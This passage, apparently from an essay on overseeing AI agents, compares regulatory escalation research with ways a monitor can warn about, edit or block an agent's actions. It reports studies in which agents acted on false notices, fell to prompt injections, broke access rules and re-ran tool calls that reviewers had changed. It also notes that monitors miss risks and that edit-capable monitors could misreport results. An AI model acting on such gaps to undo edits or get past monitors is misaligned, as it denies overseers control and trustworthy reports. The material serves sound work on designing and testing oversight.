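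In Scholz's basic game, the agency learns after each round what the firm did. But most regulators can inspect only some firms, and legal limits often keep fines low. Harrington's 1988 economic model explains how escalation might produce compliance even with limited inspections and low fines. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the model on 114 Purdue University students, who played the role of firms and earned real money.

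The model divides firms into a lenient group and a strict group. In the experiment, a student in the lenient group faced a 20% chance of inspection each round and a fine of 50 points for a violation. In the strict group, the chance was 50% and the fine 300 points. A student caught in a violation in the lenient group moved to the strict group. For a student in the strict group who passed an inspection, the researchers set the chance of release at either 10% or 90%.

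Suppose complying costs 200 points per round. In the strict group, the expected fine for a violation is only 150, so a student considering only the current round would violate. But complying also gives the student a chance of release to the lenient group. Each round had a 90% chance of leading to another, so a student who always violated in the strict group would lose 1,500 points on average. Complying in the strict group and violating in the lenient one would cost an average of 877 points if the chance of release was 90%, but 1,737 if it was 10%. The model therefore predicts that everyone in the strict group will comply if the chance of release is 90%, and that no one will if it is 10%. Economists call the extra compliance "leverage", because the regulator gets it without raising the fine.

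The students' behavior in the strict group changed far less sharply.

| Cost of complying | Chance of release | Predicted violations | Observed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 200 | 90% | 0% | 37% |
| 200 | 10% | 100% | 49% |
| 375 | 90% | 100% | 64% |
| 375 | 10% | 100% | 81% |

When complying cost 200 points, increasing the chance of release should have eliminated violations, but it only reduced them from 49% to 37%. The rates fell somewhat with experience, to 47% and 29% in the last three of the seven series of rounds that each student played. Even when complying cost only 7 points, 15% of choices in the strict group were violations. Cason and Gangadharan found that the results fit a model in which people make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more. A regulator that sets penalties just high enough to make compliance worthwhile should therefore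 expect many violations.

Escalation also did little to improve compliance in the lenient group. The model predicts that students there will violate whenever complying costs 100 points or more, and they did so in 73% to 93% of those choices. With these penalties, the threat of the strict group mainly affected students already in it. No one tried to persuade the students, so the experiment shows only what mild enforcement achieves without dialogue.

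Cason and Gangadharan also point out a danger in escalation that can't be reversed. In a related model, habitual offenders go into a group they can never leave, which can greatly reduce violations. But if inspectors sometimes mistake a compliant firm for a violator, every firm eventually ends up in that group.

### Escalation at polluting plants

The best evidence that escalation matters outside the laboratory comes from a study of the EPA. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated what would happen if the agency stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164%. Keeping damage at its current level would take 519% more in fines.

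Blundell and colleagues describe the method in detail in an earlier working paper (2018). They used more than 2.3 million quarterly records from 2007 to 2013, covering nearly all industrial plants in highly polluting industries. They modeled each plant as deciding every quarter whether to invest in pollution control, given its current status and what it expected regulators to do. From the plants' actual decisions, they inferred how costly each outcome was to the plants. For 96% of plants, an investment was as costly as a fine of between $218,000 and $450,000. In a simpler version of the model that treated all plants alike, being a high priority violator was as costly as an extra fine of $10,900 per quarter.

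With these estimates, they simulated other systems of fines. When every violator paid the same fine, nearly 23 times as many plants were high priority violators, and regulators had to carry out 120% more inspections. Under the actual system, many plants invest to avoid higher fines, so regulators can keep fines low for plants that fix their problems promptly.

Blundell and colleagues also simulated fines proportional to the damage each plant caused, as economists often recommend. To hold total pollution at its current level, these fines would have to total 413% more than existing fines. So a regulator that considers only the harm from each violation loses much of the benefit of considering the offender's record. But escalating more steeply than the EPA already does would make little difference to pollution.

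These figures come from simulations, because the EPA has not abolished escalation. The simulations assume that plants plan ahead and understand how their status affects future fines. The students in the laboratory responded only partially to such incentives, and if plants do the same, the effect of ending escalation could be smaller than simulated. But a large company with lawyers and engineers probably plans better than a student in a 45-minute session.

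### How often regulators escalate in practice

Many regulators endorse responsive regulation, but their inspectors may not follow it. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) asked firms how a regulator had reacted to them during an investigation and how the firms had responded. They tested two versions of the theory. In the "tit for tat" version, the regulator answers cooperation with leniency and resistance with toughness. The "restorative justice" version emphasizes dialogue and repairing harm.

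The study found little tit-for-tat. Where it did occur, there was a little evidence that it improved firms' behavior and none that it improved their attitudes. For the restorative version, there was clearer evidence of better attitudes but no effect on behavior. Because so few firms experienced tit-for-tat, the study is a stronger test of whether regulators use it than of whether it works.

The data came from a 2004–2005 survey of 999 large Australian businesses about the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In a further analysis, *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen (2011) sorted the businesses into those that saw the ACCC as threatening, those that saw it as unthreatening, and a minority that saw it as both strong and fair. This minority had better attitudes toward compliance and managed it better. Seeing the ACCC only as a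 threat had some influence on how businesses managed compliance, but a company's resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the regulator. It is also uncertain whether better opinions of the ACCC led to better compliance or the other way around, since a business with a good compliance program has less reason to resent the ACCC.

Reviews of other research are similarly mixed. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* summarizes a search of more than 1,000 articles that cite Ayres and Braithwaite's book. Only 30 directly measured how well responsive regulation performed, and they covered 24 separate examples. The approach did better than the alternatives in eight and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no clear difference or the result depended on how inspectors applied it and firms experienced it. Many of the studies gave no figures, so the count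 can't show how large the gains and losses were.

### When to start higher

Critics object that some violations are too serious for persuasion. A regulator that begins with dialogue risks letting the firm do more harm before the regulator escalates. The argument from repeated play is also weakest for irreversible harm, since there may be no later round in which to punish the firm or let it make amends. Braithwaite answers that the regulator can override the presumption in favor of starting with persuasion when there are compelling reasons. He clearly expects such cases to be rare, since he applies the presumption to nuclear safety.

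Part of the disagreement disappears if the regulator decides separately whether to stop the harm and whether to punish the firm. An inspector can order a dangerous machine to stop immediately and then discuss calmly with the manager how to make it safe. Similarly, a monitor can block one deletion and explain why. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a forced stop is a disruptive intervention, and the regulator has used it before trying anything milder.

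Starting gently can also make a regulator look weak. A study of environmental enforcement in China, in the Regulatory Frontlines review, found that where the rule of law is weak, a friendly approach may convince firms that they can manipulate the regulator. The review concludes that regulators in such places may need to "go hard, go early". In other places, a fine at the start may be useful to show that the regulator is willing to impose one. This is consistent with Scholz's model, in which tit-for-tat works only if the firm believes the agency will retaliate.

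### Inconsistent inspectors

The pyramid gives inspectors wide discretion. Without training or written guidance, two inspectors may treat the same violation differently, or one may favor firms she likes. Firms then can't predict what will happen if they refuse to cooperate, which weakens both the threat and the promise of forgiveness. The problem grows when several agencies or courts share responsibility, because one may be patient with a firm while another prosecutes it.

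Firms may misread even a consistent inspector. According to the Regulatory Frontlines review, firms tend to see regulators as harsher than intended, and firms that know little about the rules may experience escalation as bullying. If a firm already distrusts the regulator, a penalty can make it more resistant, which leads to another penalty. Regulators may also spend their time on easy cases, where escalation is simple, and avoid complicated ones where they might make an embarrassing mistake.

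Supporters of the theory usually reply that these are failures of practice, which regulators can reduce by training staff and explaining the steps to firms in advance. This defense is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because supporters can blame almost any bad result on poor implementation.

### The compliance trap

Training doesn't help when firms think the rule itself is wrong. In *The "Compliance" Trap*, Parker (2006) studied how the ACCC enforced the law against cartels, in which competitors secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. She used 83 interviews with ACCC staff, lawyers and businesspeople, and focused on four cases that people involved considered among the regulator's greatest successes.

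The fines alone were too small to deter anyone. The cartel's estimated profits were more than twice the penalties in a case about electrical transformers, and more than 50 times the penalties in one about fire protection. But much larger fines could have bankrupted some of the small firms involved and harmed employees who had done nothing wrong. Researchers call this problem the deterrence trap.

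The ACCC got around it by adding other kinds of pressure. It investigated individual managers as well as companies, required firms to set up compliance programs, and told the press how much damage cartels did. This partly worked. The freight company TNT settled in one afternoon for A$6 million, largely because of legal costs, bad publicity and the demands on its managers' time. But it said publicly that it had settled for commercial reasons and did not accept that it was guilty.

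Many businesspeople didn't regard cartels as immoral, so they saw the ACCC's methods as unfair. Lawyers told Parker that some clients had been willing to comply but became resentful after the ACCC took action against them. Large companies also complained to government ministers. The government reappointed the ACCC's chair, Allan Fels, for three years and eight months instead of the usual five years.

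Parker calls this the compliance trap. A regulator that takes a strong moral position without political support may lose both the firms' goodwill and its own authority. If it goes easy on firms to avoid conflict, it has little effect. If it leaves everything to the courts, it falls back on fines that don't deter. The regulator can escape the trap only if businesses and the public come to see the law as legitimate, which it can't bring about alone. Since Parker chose successful cases, the problem may be worse elsewhere, though her interviews can't show how common it is.

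A later article, *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019), broadens this into the hypothesis that tit-for-tat is more likely to work when people morally support the content of the law, accept the authority of whoever made it, and agree with its standard of guilt. A firm that meets all three conditions can see a penalty as deserved, but one that rejects the law is more likely to see it as an attack.

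Braithwaite accepts much of this. He recommends the pyramid for just laws, and expects that when a law's justice is in doubt, the dialogue at the base will be mainly about the law itself. Parker doesn't conclude that regulators should give up on persuasion. She recommends that they refuse settlements in which a firm admits an offense only for the purposes of the case, and that they have criminal penalties available to show that society takes the offense seriously.

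She also describes a case in which dialogue succeeded. An insurance company's agents had misled Aboriginal people in remote parts of northern Australia into buying policies. Senior executives traveled there to meet the victims, then apologized publicly, paid generous compensation and helped fund consumer education.

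## Warning the agent or a person

A monitor usually has only a sentence or two to persuade the agent, whereas a regulator can spend months persuading a firm. The decision stays with the recipient, so a warning helps only if the recipient can judge the action better than the monitor can and then acts on that judgment. A monitor that already knew everything the agent knows would have little reason to leave the decision to the agent. On the shared server, the monitor may know that two other users changed files in the directory this morning, while the agent knows whether the user called the files disposable. A warning that includes the modification dates lets the agent weigh both facts.

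### Recipient, timing and content

A warning can reach the agent at several points. A developer can put a general warning in the agent's instructions before the run starts, which adds no delay but can't mention the details of a particular action. The monitor can attach a warning to material the agent has just read, as Claude Code's auto mode does with suspicious web content. It can also send a proposed call back to the agent once, with a warning, before letting it run. This takes longer but lets the warning refer to the exact command.

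A warning to a person has to leave them time to act. Unlike a hold, it doesn't pause the action, so `rm -rf` may finish before anyone opens the message. Warning a person works best for actions that take effect later or that someone can undo. If the agent schedules the deletion for midnight, a message at noon gives the colleague who owns the files twelve hours to object. She can also judge the deletion better than the agent can, because she knows what the files are. But people who get too many warnings may stop reading them closely.

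The message can contain a label, a reason, an alternative or some combination. For the deletion, the label might be "high risk", the reason that two people changed files there today, and the alternative to list the files that no one has opened for a year. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) sends the agent feedback where some other systems end the run. One of its hints, "Perhaps you should try other safer tool calls", identifies neither the problem nor a particular alternative. The message in *MENTOR* (2026) is more specific. An agent that tries to book a trip before checking the distance receives the rule from the policy manual and a suggested tool call. *MENTOR* also blocks the booking, but a monitor could use the same message as a warning.

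### The EPA's letters to contractors

In 2023, the EPA tested several wordings of a message on people who seemed to be breaking one of its rules. Short, Toffel and colleagues designed the experiment with the agency's staff and describe it in *Sending a Message* (2026). The rule requires contractors to hold a certificate if their work disturbs lead paint in homes, childcare centers or preschools built before 1978. Applying is simple, but only about 3% of the California contractors who probably needed a certificate had one. The EPA carried out just over 1,100 lead-paint inspections a year, enough to reach fewer than 0.5% of renovators, and had no money for more.

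The researchers randomly assigned 25,000 contractors without a current certificate to five groups of 5,000. The EPA sent letters to four groups, and the researchers counted new certificates over the next four months. The plain letter explained the rule and how to apply, and mentioned penalties without emphasizing them. The other three letters each added a short passage. In the deterrence letter, the EPA added that it prioritizes inspections of firms without a certificate and that many of the firms it inspects have to pay penalties. In the moral appeal, it described how lead harms children and adults, and wrote that the community's health depended on the contractor. In the market appeal, it pointed out that the retailer Home Depot hires only certified contractors to work on older housing.

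| Letter | All contractors | Never certified | Certificate expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 4.8% | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Plain information | 4.0% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Moral appeal | 3.3% | 1.9% | 7.6% |
| Market appeal | 2.5% | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| No letter | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Receiving any letter mattered far more than its wording. Even the least effective letter raised the certification rate more than tenfold. The deterrence letter raised it only 0.8 percentage points more than the plain information letter, and that whole gain came from contractors who had never held a certificate. In that group, the deterrence letter led to 42 more certificates than the plain one. Among contractors whose certificates had expired, it led to four fewer, a difference that could easily be chance. Short and colleagues suggest that contractors with expired certificates may have needed only a reminder, or may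 have known from experience that an inspection was unlikely.

Adding an argument could make the letter less effective. The market appeal did worse than the plain letter in both groups. The moral appeal did worse among contractors with expired certificates and made no clear difference among the others. Perhaps some contractors mistook the Home Depot passage for advertising, and some who had already trained in lead safety resented the suggestion that they were endangering children.

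The results count against the idea that a regulator should keep threats in the background and rely on appeals to conscience or self-interest. But they are a limited test of responsive regulation. Even the plain letter mentioned penalties, none of the letters began the kind of dialogue that Braithwaite recommends, and the experiment did not include a harsher response to contractors who ignored their letters. The threat also worked without any increase in inspections, but it may become less effective once contractors notice that no inspector comes, as Scholz's model would predict. Large companies with lawyers might discount it from the start.

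Even 4.8% is a very low heed rate, although some recipients may not have done work that the rule covers. The letters were still worth sending because they cost little and the EPA couldn't afford a stronger response. When a monitor can edit or block an action, there is less reason to rely on a warning that so few recipients heed.

### Optional advice compared with a gate

AI agents respond to warnings much more readily than the contractors did, but the response often doesn't make the action safer. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of using a predictor, a language model that forecasts whether a proposed action will break a safety rule. In the first, the agent worked without the predictor. In the second, the agent could request a forecast but was free to ignore it. In the third, a gate checked each eligible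 action, blocked those the predictor rated too risky and returned them to the agent for revision.

The study tested four models on digital tasks such as handling complaints and filing compliance reports. The safety score measures how well the agent stayed within its permitted tools, data and flows of information. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Safety: none / advice / gate | Completion: none / advice / gate |
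|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 |

The agents asked for advice in 25% to 47% of these tasks. After receiving it, they changed their proposed action 88% to 95% of the time, but safety improved in only 0% to 20% of cases. With advice, the safety score rose for two models and fell for the other two. A developer who counted every changed action as a heeded warning would therefore greatly overestimate how often agents heed warnings. Some changes may not have been responses to a forecast of risk. In one recorded run, the predictor reported zero risk, but its message still included an instruction to generate a safer action.

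The gate raised the safety score for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, and reduced task completion for three of them. It also used about 6.3 times as many tokens per task as working without the predictor, compared with about 2.1 times for advice. (Tokens are the units of text that a model processes, and developers usually pay by the token.)

In a second set of tests, agents carried out simulated household tasks, and the results were mixed. With the gate, the share of tasks that were both successful and confirmed safe rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell for the other three models. The agents rarely asked for advice. GPT-5.6-Terra never did, yet its share of safe successes fell from 27.5% to 22.0% when advice was available, so the fall must have come from chance or from the presence of the tool. Several of the other differences are no larger than this, so they are weak evidence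 for or against warnings.

The advice did so little partly because the predictor missed many risks, especially those several steps ahead. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, advice from either of two other predictor models also lowered the safety score.

Agents also took forecasts of zero risk as reassurance that an action was safe. In one case, an agent had drafted a compliance report and asked for a forecast because filing it could not be undone. The predictor found no problem, and the agent filed the report, breaking a rule about access to other cases. This is a reason for a monitor to stay silent when it detects no risk.

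A suggested alternative can fail too. In a household task with the gate, an agent proposed pouring water near a live power strip. The predictor's suggested alternative was to switch off the strip first, but the simulation didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, with the strip still on, the predictor gave the action a lower risk score and the gate let it through.

### Why the comparison should be a placebo

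Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the gate's benefits came from its explanations by keeping its verdicts but replacing the explanations with unrelated text. For Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The explanations therefore helped this agent finish its work, but they weren't needed for the gate to make it safer. Results varied by model, and for Gemini the unrelated text lowered both scores.

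With the verdicts reversed as well, Qwen's safety score was 90.1, but completion was only 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few opportunities to break a rule, so a better safety score doesn't prove that the agent understood or used what it was told. These tests used the gate, so they don't show how agents respond to a corrupted warning that they are free to ignore.

The developer should therefore compare a warning with a placebo, a message sent at the same point, with the same length and format, but with no information about the risk. For the deletion, the placebo might be a notice that the monitoring service has returned the call and that the agent may submit it again. Suppose the agent drops 60 of 100 harmful deletions after a real warning and 45 after the placebo. The interruption alone then accounts for 45, and the warning's content for the other 15. The developer should run the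 same test on good deletions, because an agent that drops everything after any interruption would appear to heed every warning.

The total effect of the warning shows whether warning is better than letting the action run, and the difference from the placebo shows whether finding and writing down the reason is worth the cost of using a model. The EPA's experiment had no placebo, such as a letter about some other program, so it can't separate the effect of learning about the rule from the effect of discovering that the EPA had the contractor's address. Short and colleagues suspect that this discovery helps explain why the threat worked.

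Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, did include a placebo. They wrote 196 false notices that requested passwords or payments, or announced changes to schedules and procedures, and paired each with a legitimate notice from the same fictional organization. Before a user asked the agents to act on a notice, some agents received a short warning about misinformation and others received the placebo, an unrelated message of similar length. The table shows the share of notices the agents acted on.

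| Model | False notice, unrelated message | False notice, forewarning | Legitimate notice, no message | Legitimate notice, forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 87% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 73% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

The unrelated message changed the rate of harmful actions by no more than four points compared with no message, so the forewarning's content mattered here. The forewarning clearly reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen3-14B, but it also made Gemini much less likely to act on legitimate notices. Longer messages that added examples of misleading notices and rebuttals did no better than the short forewarning, which is consistent with the EPA's experience. Four of the five models are small and fairly old, so newer agents may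 respond differently.

In all these conditions, the agents rated each notice's credibility before acting. Without that step, harmful actions rose by 15 points on average, which suggests that asking about credibility can itself work as a warning. Yet agents that had not been forewarned still acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices they had rated untrustworthy. Gemini refused every false request for a password or payment, but acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules and procedures, even though it rated their credibility at only 1.7 out of 7 on average. Telling an agent that something is suspicious may therefore achieve little if the agent already suspects it and doesn't consider the action dangerous.

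Specific recommendations can have a much stronger effect, whether good or bad. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) took 959 runs in which one agent had sent advice to another and replaced the advice with a neutral message. When the original advice was to complete a required step first, the second agent broke the safety rule in none of 713 runs, compared with 39 after the neutral message. When the advice was to go straight ahead, it broke the rule in 218 of 219 runs, compared with 21. Suggesting a good alternative to an agent this compliant is very effective, but the agent will probably follow a bad suggestion too.

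In other settings, a real explanation does no better than a placebo. In a test reported in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models acting as judges were right 47.9% of the time with real explanations, 45.8% with placebo explanations and 45.0% with none. These differences could be due to chance.

### Whether reasons change what agents do

Explaining a refusal helps agents recover from it, though the effect can be small. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested five models on simulated customer-service tasks, comparing bare refusals with refusals that gave the broken rule and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. With explanations, the agents met the missing requirement and then completed 9.1% of the refused actions, compared with 5.5% with bare refusals. Blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, partly because agents stopped repeating the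 same call. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance. The low recovery rate is partly explained by refused actions that had no acceptable version.

The benefit can be larger when only part of the agent's plan is harmful. This often happens in a prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads while doing legitimate work. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first tested existing monitors and found that even when the monitors detected an attack, they stopped it less than 38% of the time.

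Sun and colleagues then trained a monitor to give structured feedback on the user's intent, the agent's reasoning and the proposed action. They compared it with Mou and colleagues' monitor in the same feedback loop. When Qwen3-32B was the agent and the attacker's instructions were in a tool's output, attacks succeeded 6.1% of the time with the new monitor and 4.2% with the older one. But the agent completed the user's real task 61.6% of the time with the new monitor and only 0.6% with the older one. When GPT-5.1 was the agent, attacks succeeded 11.4% of the time with the new monitor and 3.5% with the older one, and the agent completed 72.8% and 52.3% of the tasks. The new monitor also chose among proceeding, revising and refusing, so the wording of its feedback can't explain the whole difference. Still, feedback that identifies the unsafe part of a plan gives the agent a better chance of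 keeping the rest.

General warnings in the agent's instructions also have some effect. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), adding a safety warning, a more restrictive tool description, or both reduced harmful tool calls by an average of 14.2 percentage points across six models. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) reports that explicit warnings reduced unsafe behavior in most models, but the effect varied by model and type of risk. Claude models had little room to improve because they rarely acted unsafely without a warning.

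Counting dropped calls can exaggerate these effects. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, five models sometimes gave a harmful answer from memory after choosing not to use the tool. Agents in *AgentLTL* (2026) rarely repeated a call after a warning, but that doesn't show whether they did the same damage another way. Developers therefore have to measure the heed rate at the end of the run, as with the effects of edits and blocks.

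### When a warning is enough

A warning also must not make the agent drop many good actions. The earlier formula for a warning's expected loss, p(1 − h)H + w, holds only if the agent never drops a good action. If it drops a share g of them, at a loss of B each, the formula needs another term, (1 − p)gB.

A warning with a high heed rate can still be the wrong choice if it also deters legitimate actions. In the test by Kanaan and colleagues, the forewarning cut Gemini's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, a heed rate of about 0.76, but its legitimate actions also fell by about 46%. Suppose an agent responded the same way to warnings about deletions on the server with a backup, where H is 20, w is 1 and B is 10. If g were zero, a warning would be the best response for p between about 0.07 and 0.34. With g at 0.46, the warning's expected loss is 5.6 + 0.2p minutes, which is more than the edit's 3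 − p at every value of p.

A warning is enough when the harm is small or recoverable, the agent or person has relevant information that the monitor lacks, and tests show that warnings lead the recipient to drop harmful actions without dropping many good ones. The monitor should state the fact that matters and, if it can, an alternative that will work. It shouldn't rely on a warning when an attacker may be influencing the agent, because the warning then depends on the agent's judgment, which the attacker is trying to corrupt.

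## Editing the action before it runs

An edit doesn't depend on the agent following a warning, but the monitor has to identify the agent's goal and a safer way to reach it. The monitor also has to report the change to the agent, because the agent plans each step from the result of the last one.

### Four kinds of edit

A monitor can edit an action by narrowing its arguments, replacing it with a reversible one, adding a missing step or removing sensitive data. The table applies each edit to the deletion on the shared server, where the agent needs to free 200 gigabytes.

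| Kind of edit | What happens instead | Space freed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the arguments | The command deletes only files that no one has opened for a year | Unknown in advance | An old file may be the only copy |
| Substitute a reversible action | The directory moves to a holding area on the same disk | None | The agent looks for something else to delete |
| Insert a missing step | The server copies the directory to another machine, then deletes it | 310 gigabytes | The copy may be slow or incomplete |
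| Remove sensitive data | The agent's report on the cleanup omits private file names | Not applicable | The reader may need the names |

Narrowing the agent's command changes it least, but requires a way to tell disposable files from valuable ones. File age is a poor test here because a colleague's finished results may be older than anything in a real cache. The narrower command may also free much less than 200 gigabytes.

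Inserting a step that copies the directory to another machine before the deletion protects the files and still frees the space, but it delays the deletion. Copying 310 gigabytes over a one-gigabit network connection takes at least 41 minutes. The monitor also has to let the deletion run only if the copy completes. Otherwise, if the copy stops halfway, the deletion will still run and half the files will be lost.

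The deletion contains no sensitive data, but a later action might. Suppose the agent is about to post a list of the deleted files to a public support forum, and some of the file names include patients' names. The monitor can replace the patients' names with placeholders, and the post still serves its purpose. The same edit would break an action that needs the data. If the monitor strips a password from a database command, the login fails, and the agent may wrongly conclude that the password has expired.

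### What an editing monitor can enforce

The theory behind these edits is older than AI agents. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), analyzed monitors that watch a program's steps and end the program when its next step would break a policy. He modeled them as security automata, abstract machines that track the past by moving between states. One of his policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state that permits every step. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to a second state, which permits everything except sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the automaton halts the program.

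Such a monitor can enforce only policies that forbid some identifiable bad event, which computer scientists call safety properties. It can stop a seller from doing other business after a customer has paid, but it can't guarantee that the customer eventually gets the service, because halting the seller wouldn't deliver it.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes three kinds of monitor that can do more than halt a program. Suppression automata can also drop a single action and let the program continue, insertion automata can add actions, and edit automata can do both.

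Ligatti and colleagues judge a monitor by two standards, soundness and transparency. Let σ be the sequence of actions the program proposes, σ′ the sequence that runs, and P the policy. The monitor is sound if whatever runs obeys the policy, so P(σ′) holds for every σ. It is transparent if, whenever P(σ) holds, σ′ ≅ σ, meaning that σ′ has the same effect as σ.

Suppose the shared server's policy allows an agent to delete a directory only after copying it to another machine. One agent proposes to list the directory, delete it and report to the user. Another includes the required copy in its proposal.

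| Monitor | If the agent proposes list, delete, report | If the agent proposes list, copy, delete, report |
|---|---|---|
| Can only halt | list | list, copy, delete, report |
| Can suppress | list, report | list, copy, delete, report |
| Can insert | list, copy, delete, report | list, copy, delete, report |
| Refuses everything | nothing | nothing |

All four monitors are sound, and all but the last are transparent. If a monitor inserted a copy before every deletion without checking whether the agent had already made one, the second agent's sequence would become list, copy, copy, delete, report. That monitor would count as transparent only if the second copy made no difference, which is doubtful when each copy takes 41 minutes.

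Neither standard ranks the ways of correcting a violation. Halting the first agent, suppressing its action and inserting another action are equally sound, but only inserting frees the disk. A sound edit can also mislead the agent. If the monitor suppresses the deletion without the agent knowing, the agent's report to the user will be false.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that, in theory, edit automata can enforce any policy on finite sequences of actions, because they can hold actions back and check what comes next before running them. In one example, a customer who takes apples has to pay for them. When the program proposes taking the apples, the automaton withholds the action until the program also proposes the payment, then runs both.

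This technique works only if the program keeps proposing actions without waiting for results. An AI agent usually waits, so it would propose taking the apples, get no result, and never reach the payment. For programs that need a result before they continue, Ligatti and colleagues use a stricter standard that requires the monitor to run each action of a compliant sequence before it considers the next. Under that standard, if the program can propose actions in any order, edit automata enforce exactly the same policies as automata that can only halt.

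A developer who lets a monitor edit an agent's actions shouldn't expect it to enforce many rules that blocking couldn't. Editing mainly helps the agent finish more of its task after it proposes an unacceptable action.

### The result that the agent sees

The 2003 model leaves out the results of actions. Even a program that reads a line of input and prints it falls outside the model, because what it prints depends on what it read. Ligatti and Reddy (2010), in *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results*, therefore proposed a model in which the monitor can change the results a program receives as well as the actions it takes. In one of their examples, a program asks for a list of files, and the monitor removes the hidden files before returning the list.

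This describes an AI agent much better. If the monitor silently changes the deletion on the shared server into a move, the agent can't tell from the output, because `rm -rf` and `mv` both normally print nothing in a Linux shell when they succeed. The agent might then look for something else to delete. It might also tell the user that it deleted `render_cache`, and the colleague would start redoing work that is still safe in the holding area.

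The monitor can prevent this by returning a different result, explaining that it moved the directory, where the files are now, and that the disk is still full. But a monitor that can rewrite results could also report a deletion that never happened. In Ligatti and Reddy's model, the policy can cover results too, so a developer could require the monitor to report every change it makes.

An agent may also undo an edit by repeating its original call. The LangChain user lesong36 reported this in *Agent re-attempts original tool call after HumanInTheLoopMiddleware edit decision*, and another user, hopegood, described a model that called the same tool with its original arguments after hopegood had changed them. This probably happens because the agent's conversation still contains the call it wrote. If the result doesn't match that call, repeating it can look like the sensible way to fix an error.

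### Tools for rewriting actions

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes the toolkit's current remedy. When a reviewer edits a call, the toolkit by default sends the model a note before the tool's result. The note contains the exact arguments that ran, an explanation that the reviewer replaced the call on purpose, and an instruction not to repeat the original. A developer can reword or remove the note. An automatic monitor could send a similar note, as long as it didn't attribute its own edits to a human.

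LangChain also advises reviewers to edit conservatively, because a large change may lead the model to change its approach and run the tool several times. Its sample configuration lets reviewers edit file writes but only approve or reject database commands. Reviewers can also answer in place of a tool, an option meant for tools that ask the user a question. The model receives that answer as a successful result, so LangChain warns against using this option to refuse an action. An agent that received "please don't delete this" as the output of a successful file deletion would have contradictory information about whether the files still exist.

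Some tools don't notify the model of edits. HexDocs' *User Input*, a guide to using Claude from the programming language Elixir, describes an "approve with changes" option in which the model receives the result but no notice that the tool call was changed. The guide recommends this option for cleaning up arguments and limiting access. An undisclosed edit may be harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the task, but the developer has to be sure of that in advance.

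Claude's hooks can edit tool calls without human involvement. In an example from Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks*, a hook adds `/sandbox` to the start of the path whenever the agent writes a file, so that the agent can't overwrite anything outside that directory. The developer can let the edited call run immediately or show it to the user for approval. The tool's result includes the new path, which gives the agent a chance to notice the change. A shell command such as `mv` prints no output when it succeeds, so the developer would need another hook to add an explanation to the result.

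Hooks can also replace a tool's output before it reaches the model. A developer could use this to remove a password from the text returned when the agent reads a log file. If one hook blocks an action, another can't unblock it by editing it.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language for controlling agents. Each rule has a trigger, a set of conditions and one or more responses. A rule for the shared server could be triggered by a shell command and apply if the command is destructive and targets a shared directory. The four possible responses are to ask the user, to have the agent reconsider, to make an edit by running an action that the developer specified in advance, and to stop the run.

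To edit, the monitor runs a specified action. The formal definition adds this action to the agent's run but does not make clear whether the agent's original action still follows, so a developer has to decide this for each rule. For example, a deletion should go ahead after the monitor inserts a backup, but not if the monitor has replaced it with a move.

Wang and colleagues report that their rules intercepted more than 90% of unsafe programs written by a coding agent and prevented every hazardous action by a simulated robot. Neither result is evidence for editing, because the rules paused or blocked actions instead of changing them. In the coding tests, the rules paused each suspicious program so that a person could inspect it, and the researchers played that person. The robot rules blocked dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, but also reduced the robot's success on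 safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%.

The tests of a self-driving system did involve edits. For example, when another vehicle was less than 10 meters ahead, one rule changed the distances the car had to keep when following, yielding and overtaking. With rules taken from earlier research on the same scenarios, the car obeyed the law every time. When OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, wrote the rules without seeing any example scenarios, they prevented violations in only five of the eight scenarios. A newer model would probably write better rules, but the comparison suggests that edits work best when someone has already worked out the right correction for that situation.

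### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

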